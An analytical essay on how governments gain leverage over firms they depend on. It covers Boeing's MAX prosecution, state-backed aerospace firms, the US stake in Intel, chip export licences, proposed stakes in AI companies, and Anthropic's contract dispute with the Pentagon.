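In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training a new aircraft requires. On the same day they agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to certain terms. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) set a total of $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them. The fine was $243.6 million, the lowest in the range recommended by the sentencing guidelines and equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

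Prosecutors decided that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor, on the grounds that the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not assisted it. Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The agreement had two days left when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, as the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, notes on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. FlightGlobal links this decision to the blowout, although the department's formal grounds concerned the programme. The department and Boeing later reached two more deals.

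| | January 2021 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Money for victims' families | $500 million | Left to the judge | $444.5 million |
| Guilty plea | No | Yes | No |
| Outside supervision | None, but Boeing reports to prosecutors | A monitor, with a Boeing veto over the government's choice | A consultant whom Boeing hires |
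| Result | Prosecutors find a breach in May 2024 | Judge rejects the deal in December 2024 | Judge dismisses the charge in November 2025 |

Judge Reed O'Connor had rejected the 2024 deal partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the monitor, and he thought the 2025 deal was worse. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he observed that prosecutors had once insisted Boeing couldn't reform itself without a monitor, and now trusted it to hire its own consultant. Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in acquittal, which O'Connor called "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He agreed with the families that the deal failed to hold Boeing accountable, but precedent allowed him to refuse it only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith. He found that they hadn't, so he dismissed the case. In the Fifth Circuit's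 *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the appeals judges ruled that they had no power to review the dismissal. They declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), so Boeing has no conviction over the MAX.

### Dependence, understaffing or mistakes

Officials may have been lenient because the country needs Boeing, but an understaffed FAA might have missed the same problem at any manufacturer. Engineers and regulators can also make mistakes that have little to do with staffing or politics. Which explanation fits depends on the stage of the case.

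Mistakes and understaffing explain much of what went wrong with certification. The FAA can't have knowingly waived a danger it didn't understand. Boeing's pilots misled one group at the agency about MCAS while other employees told a different group about its wider role, and the two groups evidently didn't compare notes. The auditors had also found the FAA short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The European regulator, which had little reason to protect a rival of Airbus, approved the MAX too, but this is only limited evidence against favoritism because it relied heavily on the FAA's work. Understaffing also doesn't explain why managers overruled their own engineers.

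The explanations also overlap, since an agency can be understaffed partly because the industry it regulates is powerful. Congress sets the FAA's budget and writes the law on delegation, and manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash, because by then it knew about the danger and still kept the aircraft in service. After the second crash, it was slower than China or the EU to ground the aircraft. The government's dependence on Boeing may have contributed to the delay, but the FAA said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes, and China was in a trade dispute with Washington that may have given it another reason to act quickly.

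The strongest evidence that dependence weakened discipline comes from the prosecution. The Justice Department already had Boeing's signed admission, so it can't blame a lack of evidence for its leniency. Boeing gets 37% of its revenue from US government contracts, according to Fortune (2024), and a conviction could have barred it from new ones. Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon waiver* (2024) reported that the company was discussing with the Pentagon how to keep its defence business. The Air Force had set a precedent in 2006 by keeping Boeing eligible for contracts after a procurement scandal. The University of Bath's *Boeing's fraud case shows that some businesses are still too big to fail* (2024) attributes such decisions to the high cost of switching suppliers. In The Spokesman-Review, Mark Lindquist, another lawyer for victims' families,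 said prosecutors were trying to provide some justice without harming Boeing's place in the economy and national security.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. Neither the 2021 agreement nor the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) includes Boeing's defence role among its stated reasons, although prosecutors did not have to list every reason. Siemens, a German company that Washington needed much less, also kept its eligibility for federal contracts when it settled a bribery case in 2008. The government relied on Boeing about as much in 2021 as in 2025, but prosecutors went from wanting no monitor to demanding one, along with a guilty plea, and then dropped both demands. Changes of administration seem to explain these shifts better. In May 2025 the department had just announced that it would use monitors less often for companies generally. The American Economic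 Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Slams DOJ's "Sweetheart Deal" with Boeing Over Deadly 737 MAX Fraud* suggests political influence, noting that Boeing gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Isolating the effect of dependence would require comparing Boeing with a similar company that the government could do without. The closest example in the MAX case is Xtra Aerospace, a small Florida firm that had rebuilt Lion Air's faulty sensor. In October 2019 the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate over missing records and inadequate facilities. Nobody seriously proposed closing Boeing. But the offences were different, and closing a repair shop would do far less damage than closing the country's only maker of large airliners, even if the government bought nothing from either.

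Boeing did face serious discipline. Grounding the 737 MAX cost it around $20 billion, and after the panel blew out, the FAA barred it from making more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025. A production limit like this hurts Boeing without taking anything away from the Pentagon, whereas a ban on defence contracts would hurt both. Ellsberg argued that threats are hard to believe when they also harm the threatener, which makes the ban a much less credible threat than the limit. Dependence on a firm probably weakens penalties that would interrupt the government's own supplies more than it weakens a regulator that can hold up the firm's commercial sales.

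### Two rescues in 1971

Governments can also gain power over a company they need by saving it from bankruptcy. Rolls-Royce and Lockheed are easy to compare because the same airliner got both into trouble. In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to develop the RB211 engine for Lockheed's TriStar at a fixed price. Development cost more than twice the original estimate, and the company went into receivership in February 1971. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office promising not to rescue failing firms. But the Royal Air Force and many foreign air forces used Rolls-Royce engines, so Heath nationalised the aero-engine business within weeks.

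As the new owner, the government persuaded Lockheed to pay more for each engine. It also wanted an assurance that Lockheed would survive to buy them, because the American company was itself short of cash after delays to the TriStar and cost overruns on a military transport plane. In August 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate.

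Lockheed stayed private, but it could not pay dividends while the guaranteed loans were outstanding. A board of the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the guarantee. These officials could protect the government's money, but they had little control over how Lockheed did business. In the early 1970s, with the guarantee in force, the company paid bribes in Japan to sell TriStars. A Senate subcommittee under Frank Church made the bribes public, and Lockheed's chairman and president resigned in February 1976. The guarantee ended the following year, and the government made a profit on its fees.

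Ownership gave the British government much greater formal power over Rolls-Royce, but the government could not always get the company to accept supervision. From 1976 a state holding company, the National Enterprise Board, held the shares. Its chairman and Rolls-Royce's chairman, Kenneth Keith, quarrelled over how closely the board should oversee the company. In November 1979 Margaret Thatcher's new government took Rolls-Royce away from the board, whose members all resigned in protest.

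Thatcher's government sold Rolls-Royce to private investors in 1987 but kept a golden share, which limits foreign shareholdings and lets ministers block the sale of important parts of the business. The government gave up its right as owner to choose which engines the company develops.

A government's bargaining power in a rescue is greatest just before it pays, so its later control depends heavily on the conditions it sets then. Washington asked Lockheed mainly for a lender's protections and got little else. The board seats in jhallard's scenario would give the government more control than Washington got over Lockheed but less than Heath got over Rolls-Royce.

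### Airbus and its state shareholders

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of European manufacturers with state backing. Most of the partners merged into a company called EADS in 2000. A shareholder pact balanced a French bloc, which included the French state, against the German carmaker Daimler, and major strategic decisions needed the consent of both.

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, disclosed that they were discussing a merger. Managers on both sides wanted it, but the British government wanted to limit state shareholdings in the new company, the French government was unwilling to give up its influence, and the German government worried about losing jobs and head-office functions to its partners. The companies abandoned the plan on 10 October. Most accounts blamed the German government, even though it did not directly own any EADS shares. It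 had influence through Daimler and as a major defence customer, so this is an example of a government exercising control without ownership.

Soon afterwards, in March 2013, EADS shareholders voted for reforms that ended the pact and the blocs' power to veto strategic decisions. France, Germany and Spain agreed to hold no more than 28% of the shares between them, though they kept separate agreements over sensitive defence work such as French missiles. EADS took the name Airbus in 2014. When it announced 15,000 job cuts in 2020, the French government called the number excessive but could not veto them.

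State ownership did not stop prosecutors from punishing Airbus, either. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay €3.6 billion to settle bribery cases in France, Britain and the United States. About €2.1 billion went to France, one of Airbus's two largest shareholders. Boeing's fines over the MAX come to less than half a billion dollars, but the offences differ too much to judge from the amounts which government was stricter. Like Boeing, Airbus avoided a conviction, which could have shut it out of public contracts.

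### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and other "middle powers" copy the original Airbus consortium. Each country would contribute a private company, such as France's Mistral, or a public laboratory to a joint Public AI Company. The members would pool their computing power, train shared models and sell them as a single product. National organisations would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft from a common manufacturer.

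The main features the proposal borrows from Airbus are state finance, early purchase commitments from governments, and a division of labour between countries. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas because they would invite political interference. They would begin with four laboratories instead of twenty, and think ten people could build a first version in three months using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing.

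An AI consortium would differ from Airbus in several ways. In the 1960s airliner makers had a few large customers, many of them national airlines that governments could steer towards a European aircraft, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of users. Airliners also stay in service for decades, but a frontier model goes out of date within months. Airbus could therefore take many years to catch up with Boeing, whereas an AI consortium would be chasing competitors that release new models several times a year. However, an AI consortium can start from other developers' published weights, which Airbus could not do with Boeing's aircraft in 1970.

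Their assumption that speculative investment in frontier training had begun to taper has aged badly. American technology companies are spending far more on computing clusters in 2026 than a consortium could match. The consortium might not need to match them if its purpose is to give governments an alternative. On the replaceability view, even a model somewhat worse than the best American ones would strengthen its members' position in negotiations, as long as officials could actually switch to it.

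Airbus's governance is a warning for an AI consortium as well as a model. The participating states kept a veto over its strategy for decades, and gave it up only after a failed merger embarrassed them. An AI consortium would have more governments to satisfy and much less time. Tan and colleagues recognise the danger and cite Gaia-X, a troubled European cloud project where politics got in the way of a commercial product. They also worry about foreign companies buying national champions, as Google did with DeepMind. A golden share like the one in Rolls-Royce could have stopped that sale far more cheaply than a new consortium, though it would not have paid for DeepMind's computing.

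The comparison is least reassuring about safety. Tan and colleagues suggest that countries could regulate their part of the consortium as a public utility, with independent safety audits funded by a levy on its revenue. They accept that the utility might capture its regulator, since the same governments could own it, buy from it and regulate it. Airbus's bribery settlement shows that a state can still punish a company it partly owns, but prosecutors in Britain and the United States, which owned no shares in Airbus, were also investigating. If most of the countries with the expertise to regulate an AI consortium also belonged to it, fewer outsiders could investigate it.

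## Does owning or licensing a firm mean directing it? Evidence from semiconductors

European governments were shareholders in Airbus from the start, whereas the United States bought into an established company when it took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. Intel is the only American firm that both develops and makes the most advanced processor chips in the United States. Governments exercise power over other chip companies through export licences or, in one Dutch case, an emergency order.

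### How Washington got its Intel shares

Intel was once the world's largest chipmaker, but it fell behind TSMC of Taiwan and lost about $19 billion in 2024. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside more than $52 billion for American chipmaking, and under it the Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to grant Intel up to $7.8 billion as it completed work on factories in four states. The government promised Intel about $3 billion more for defence and intelligence chips under a separate programme, Secure Enclave. Intel's finance chief called the grant contract "ironclad" in December 2024.

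President Trump wanted to scrap the CHIPS Act, and in spring 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that he might withhold grants. By late June Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the company's directors and the Commerce Department. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had suggested Intel give the United States 10% of the company, and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

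*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from the lawsuit, drawing on a WIRED report. The documents show that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

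Ellsberg's point about threats helps explain why this worked. Washington could hardly ruin its only domestic maker of advanced chips, so a threat to do so would have been hard to believe. Withholding grants and attacking the chief executive did Washington little harm, and Shapiro's vagueness left the directors to imagine what else might happen. The ironclad contract didn't help much, because a company that needs cash can't wait years for a court to enforce it.

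Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to extortion and say it negotiated better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The board may have won those terms even if it felt it had no real choice about the shares. Paisner also argues that no law allows the government to acquire stock in a company like Intel, and Intel itself warned investors that a court or Congress might void the deal. A federal judge in Delaware will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

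### What the shares allow

The government used no new money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, a notice to investors, shows that the $8.9 billion consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and said the country had paid nothing for them.

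However, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August lists conditions that the Commerce Department dropped from the grant contract.

| Subject | Grant contract of November 2024 | After the share deal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Intel got money as its projects reached milestones | Intel got the remaining $5.7 billion at once |
| Profits | Intel owed the government part of any unusually high cash flow from each project | No such payments, but the government gains if the shares rise |
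| Workforce | Intel had to follow special workforce policies | Only ordinary law applies |
| Use of grants | No dividends or share buybacks | The same |
| Expansion abroad | Limits on new capacity in certain countries | The same |

The government therefore had more detailed power over Intel's factories as a grant-giver than it has as an owner. Intel had announced in July 2025 that it would slow construction in Ohio. Under the old contract, officials could have suspended payments if Intel missed a completion date. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that Intel received its money with "no meaningful strings attached".

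The government's shares carry votes, but it has agreed to limits on how it uses them. It has no board seat and no special right to information. It must back the board's nominees and proposals, except where the law forbids this or a vote would breach the deal, stop Intel from carrying it out, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Because the government can vote freely only to protect its own contract, it can't change the company's strategy. The arrangement strengthens the directors, who can count on almost a tenth of the votes, and Paisner's lawsuit accuses them of taking that voting power for themselves. A critic who had helped to expose Tan's investments in Chinese startups wrote in Fortune (2025) that the deal gave the government no means of control.

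One term of the government's investment in Intel does give it some influence over the company's strategy. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. That right would have been worth little more than $1 billion when Intel's shares traded at around $25, but about $19 billion at $100, roughly the price in October 2026. Other shareholders would bear most of that cost. Intel can still sell the foundry, but until the right expires in August 2030, a sale would cost them more as the share price rises.

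### What Intel has done since

Tan said in October 2026 that the government had no influence over Intel's governance, according to IT之家's *陈立武：美国政府不会干预英特尔经营，公司重组工作已完成80%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. A share issue in August had diluted the government's stake to about 8.2%. The original 433.3 million shares were worth about $43 billion.

Tan would be unlikely to admit to taking orders. Cult of Mac relays a report that he visits the Commerce Department every month and often discusses customers with Lutnick by phone. Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump's Backing* (2025) notes that Intel also put a former Trump economic adviser in charge of government affairs. Such contacts could let officials influence the company without casting a vote, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

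The best-documented pressure was on another company, Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that in August 2025, while Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was lobbying against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel in June 2026, and Intel's shares rose 11% that day. The companies had been talking for months, and neither confirmed his announcement at the time, according to Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal*. The White House may have brought about the deal, or Trump may have claimed credit for one that a global chip shortage was already making attractive.

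The government's power over Apple came from the tariff, which officials could have threatened without owning any Intel shares. Owning the shares probably gave them more reason to find customers for Intel, and they seem to have done more of that than managing the company.

### Forty companies

By November 2026 the United States held stakes in 40 companies, in industries from chips and critical minerals to quantum computing and nuclear energy, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that no agency publishes an official list, so counts differ. Earlier in the year the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, 17 of them at the Commerce Department.

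The description of Klaassen's article calls the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". Intel's terms don't fit the phrase "bids for control", but other deals differ. When Washington financed the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, it combined $50 million of equity with a $620 million Pentagon loan and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. A lender of that size can set conditions that a small shareholder can't. The strongest example is US Steel, where the government has no ordinary stake but holds a golden share that carries veto rights. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan. The government could not have blocked such a decision with its 433 million Intel shares.

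### ASML and two governments' licences

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government owns none of it but can block some of its most valuable sales, because the machines need export licences.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. American officials then lobbied the Dutch, including during Prime Minister Mark Rutte's visit to the White House in July 2019, and the Dutch let the licence lapse. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Dutch government extended its licensing requirements to ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, an older technology that can still make fairly advanced chips. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for machines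 the company had been due to ship.

Washington could press the Dutch because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, and those parts give the United States a legal basis for controlling the machines directly. It used this power in October 2023 to restrict two older models. The Dutch took over licensing those models in September 2024, so ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington, but Dutch officials enforced much the same limits.

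ASML opposed tighter export limits, which its managers argued would push China to build its own machines. It didn't get the rules reversed, but it kept a large business in the sales they still allowed. China provided about 36% of its sales in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought equipment while they could.

ASML lost its argument with the Dutch government over sales to China, but it did better when it wanted public investment, which the government could provide. In early 2024 the company hinted that it might expand abroad because of Dutch limits on migration and poor infrastructure around its headquarters. Within weeks the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and power in the region. The Dutch need ASML's jobs, but they also need good relations with Washington, and they could restrict its sales to China without driving it out of the country.

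### Nvidia and a price for permission

Nvidia, the American designer of most advanced AI chips, is better evidence that a company can change its own government's mind. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the limits, officials tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

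Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese rivals a protected market. He met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia said officials had assured it that it would get the licences. In August Trump confirmed the unusual condition that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, down from the 20% he said he had first asked for. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share.

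Officials changed course here after a company opposed their policy, which is close to the evidence of influence that the 2025 filings on AI policy could not provide. But Huang was probably pressing for a change that others wanted too. The United States was trying to get China to resume exports of rare earths, and Lutnick linked the H20 decision to those talks. Some of Trump's advisers also believed, as Huang did, that China should depend on American chips.

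Charging for permission also created a legal problem, because American law bars fees for export licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The January 2026 version worked around this with a 25% import tariff, which the government would collect when H200 chips bound for China first entered the United States for independent testing. The Commerce Department said it would judge licence applications case by case, and capped each chip's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers.

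Nvidia needed both governments' permission to sell its chips in China. Huang had persuaded Washington to allow sales, but Beijing could still stop Chinese companies from buying. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned the H20's security and told companies to avoid it, so Nvidia sold very few. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked the H200 as well, before Beijing allowed some purchases. Nvidia told investors the next month that Washington had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it hadn't yet earned anything from them.

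The revenue share also makes the export licence both a security control and a source of public money. Once the government takes a quarter of each sale, refusing an export on security grounds costs it revenue, and the company can present a riskier sale as good for the Treasury.

### Nexperia and emergency control

The Dutch government went beyond licensing with Nexperia and tried to control the company's internal decisions. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions.

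On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that nobody had used this way before. His order stopped the chipmaker Nexperia from moving assets, technology or key staff for a year without his approval, though production could continue. He said he feared that the company's chipmaking knowledge would leave Europe. Within days a court in Amsterdam, acting on a complaint from Nexperia's European managers, suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent trustee.

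Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions on its parent. The Dutch government said it had acted independently. It may have had its own reasons, but many observers were unconvinced because Washington had, the day before the order, extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already under them.

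On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Roughly 70% of Nexperia's chips go to China for packaging, so within weeks carmakers warned of shortages and Honda cut production in North America. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China began allowing some shipments again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill.

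The company remained divided after the suspension. The court's measures stayed in force, and the European head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, which looked for other suppliers. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech still owned the company but did not run it, and the European managers who ran the head office did not control the main packaging plant.

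The Dutch government's order was legally valid over everything within its jurisdiction, but it lasted seven weeks. China controlled a stage of production that nobody could quickly replace, and that mattered more than the legal order or ownership of the shares. This suggests that where a company's work physically happens can decide who controls it in a crisis. An AI company with data centres in another country would face a similar risk.

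### TSMC between two governments

Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and supplied nearly half of its initial capital. Its National Development Fund has since reduced its holding to about 6.4% and has a seat on the board. In *Intel CEO Says U.S. Government Stake Was a “Deliberate” Move* (Zuhair), Intel's CEO, Tan, likens Washington's purchase of Intel shares to Taiwan's support for TSMC. The comparison overstates Washington's role, because although Washington owns a larger share of Intel than Taiwan does of TSMC, it has no board seat and invested decades after Intel was founded.

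Taiwan's power over TSMC comes mainly from law. The company needs government approval for large investments abroad, and in 2025 legislators strengthened the government's authority to refuse on national security grounds. Officials have said that overseas factories must use technology at least two generations behind the best in Taiwan. When TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, its Arizona factory was making much less advanced 4-nanometre chips. Many Taiwanese think other countries will care more about defending the island while they need its factories.

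The United States owns no part of TSMC but has repeatedly changed whom it serves. In 2020 American rules on chips made with American equipment forced it to stop supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. In late 2024 American officials told it to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Tariff threats and demand from American customers have also led TSMC to build factories in the United States. Its planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion by March 2025.

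Neither government gets everything it wants. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, and Taiwan's negotiators refused. The following January, Taiwanese companies did promise $250 billion of American investment in a trade deal that lowered tariffs. When officials considered taking shares in exchange for CHIPS Act grants in August 2025, TSMC's managers reportedly discussed returning their grant. The administration then indicated that it would not seek stakes in companies that were increasing their American investments. TSMC could afford to do without its $6.6 billion grant, while Intel was short of money and under personal attack from the president. This difference explains why Intel gave up shares and TSMC did not better than Washington's need for each company does, since Washington depended more on TSMC's chips than on Intel's.

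### Shares in AI companies

In June 2026, Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". Under the plan Deutscher (2026) describes in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, OpenAI would donate equity to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, and OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that April. The plan was still a proposal when Deutscher reported it, and nobody had settled the size of the stakes or which companies would take part.

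Sanders announced his plan for a 50% stake the same week, and Trump said the two were not far apart on economics. Their plans differ a great deal on control. A fund that holds donated shares and pays dividends would share out the profits without necessarily having any say in how a company trains or releases its models. On terms like Intel's, the fund's votes would even protect managers from other shareholders. Half of the ordinary shares would normally let the government block a board it disliked, but frontier companies have unusual structures. In late 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed the company's directors, and at Anthropic a trust could elect a majority of them. A stake that left these powers in place might give the government little authority, even if it brought in a lot of money.

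Officials who wanted authority could bargain for narrower rights, such as a veto over moving model weights abroad or a right to receive safety-test results. They would have the most leverage before signing, as Lockheed's rescue showed. A company that donates its shares has less reason to accept such terms than one that needs money. Export controls on AI models already let officials restrict who uses a model without owning any of the company.

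Ownership could also weaken safety enforcement. A fund that pays dividends to voters gives politicians a reason to oppose anything that lowers an AI company's profits, including an order to delay a release. Washington's search for customers for Intel suggests this incentive would be real. The Cato Institute (2026), whose writers oppose government stakes in general, worries instead that a later administration could use the precedent to take direct control of company boards. Both could happen in turn if one president leaves a company alone because its shares are rising and the next uses the same shares to demand something.

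Foreign buyers might react to a government stake even if it were purely passive. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and told investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. AI companies would have the same problem with customers who already wonder whether Washington can cut them off. They could lose some of the foreign business that helps them resist their own government.

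## Can an AI company refuse its military? Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when the two disagreed over military uses of Anthropic's model, Claude, so the Pentagon had to rely on contracts, threats and penalties. The dispute reached two federal courts. No court ever tested Qwest's claim that officials had punished it, but the judges in Anthropic's cases could read the negotiators' emails and the government's stated reasons. This is therefore the best-documented case of an AI company refusing its own government.

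### The demand for "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic let these customers use Claude in ways it did not allow the public to, including for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting an AI system attack people without human control.

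For about two years the Pentagon accepted these terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, one of four $200 million contracts. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, and officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

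Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the last two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

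That argument explains why Anthropic would not settle for "lawful". A promise to obey the law protects people only from what the law already forbids. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the clause would have given the Pentagon the residual right to decide on every use legislators had not yet considered.

### Restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce

The two limits were only contract terms. Once Anthropic had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included a safeguard that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. If an official had used Claude to search Americans' private data, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

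Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon was its control over future models. A deployed version of Claude doesn't change, so the department needed Anthropic to train each replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then tested. If Anthropic objected to how the military used one model, it could decline to supply the next. This may be one reason officials fought so hard over limits that Anthropic had no way to police.

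Michael gave other reasons. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

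### Two threats and a penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

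The two threats contradict each other, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, whereas the label treats its supplier as a danger. An official who seriously feared sabotage by a company would not force it to keep supplying software.

The two threats make sense together as a bargaining tactic, though. If Anthropic thought the Pentagon needed Claude too much to ban it, the Pentagon could use the Act to keep it. If Anthropic doubted that the Act could override its contract terms, it still faced the threat of a ban.

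Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. No American company had publicly received the label before, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster.

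Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and the same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The next day, the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Claude. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were still using Claude.

### Why there were two lawsuits

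Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it worried about tampering with the military's computer equipment. That law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

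A company has 60 days to challenge a designation under the 2018 law, and must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in Washington against its designation under the 2018 law and one in San Francisco against its designation under the 2010 law, as well as Trump's and Hegseth's orders.

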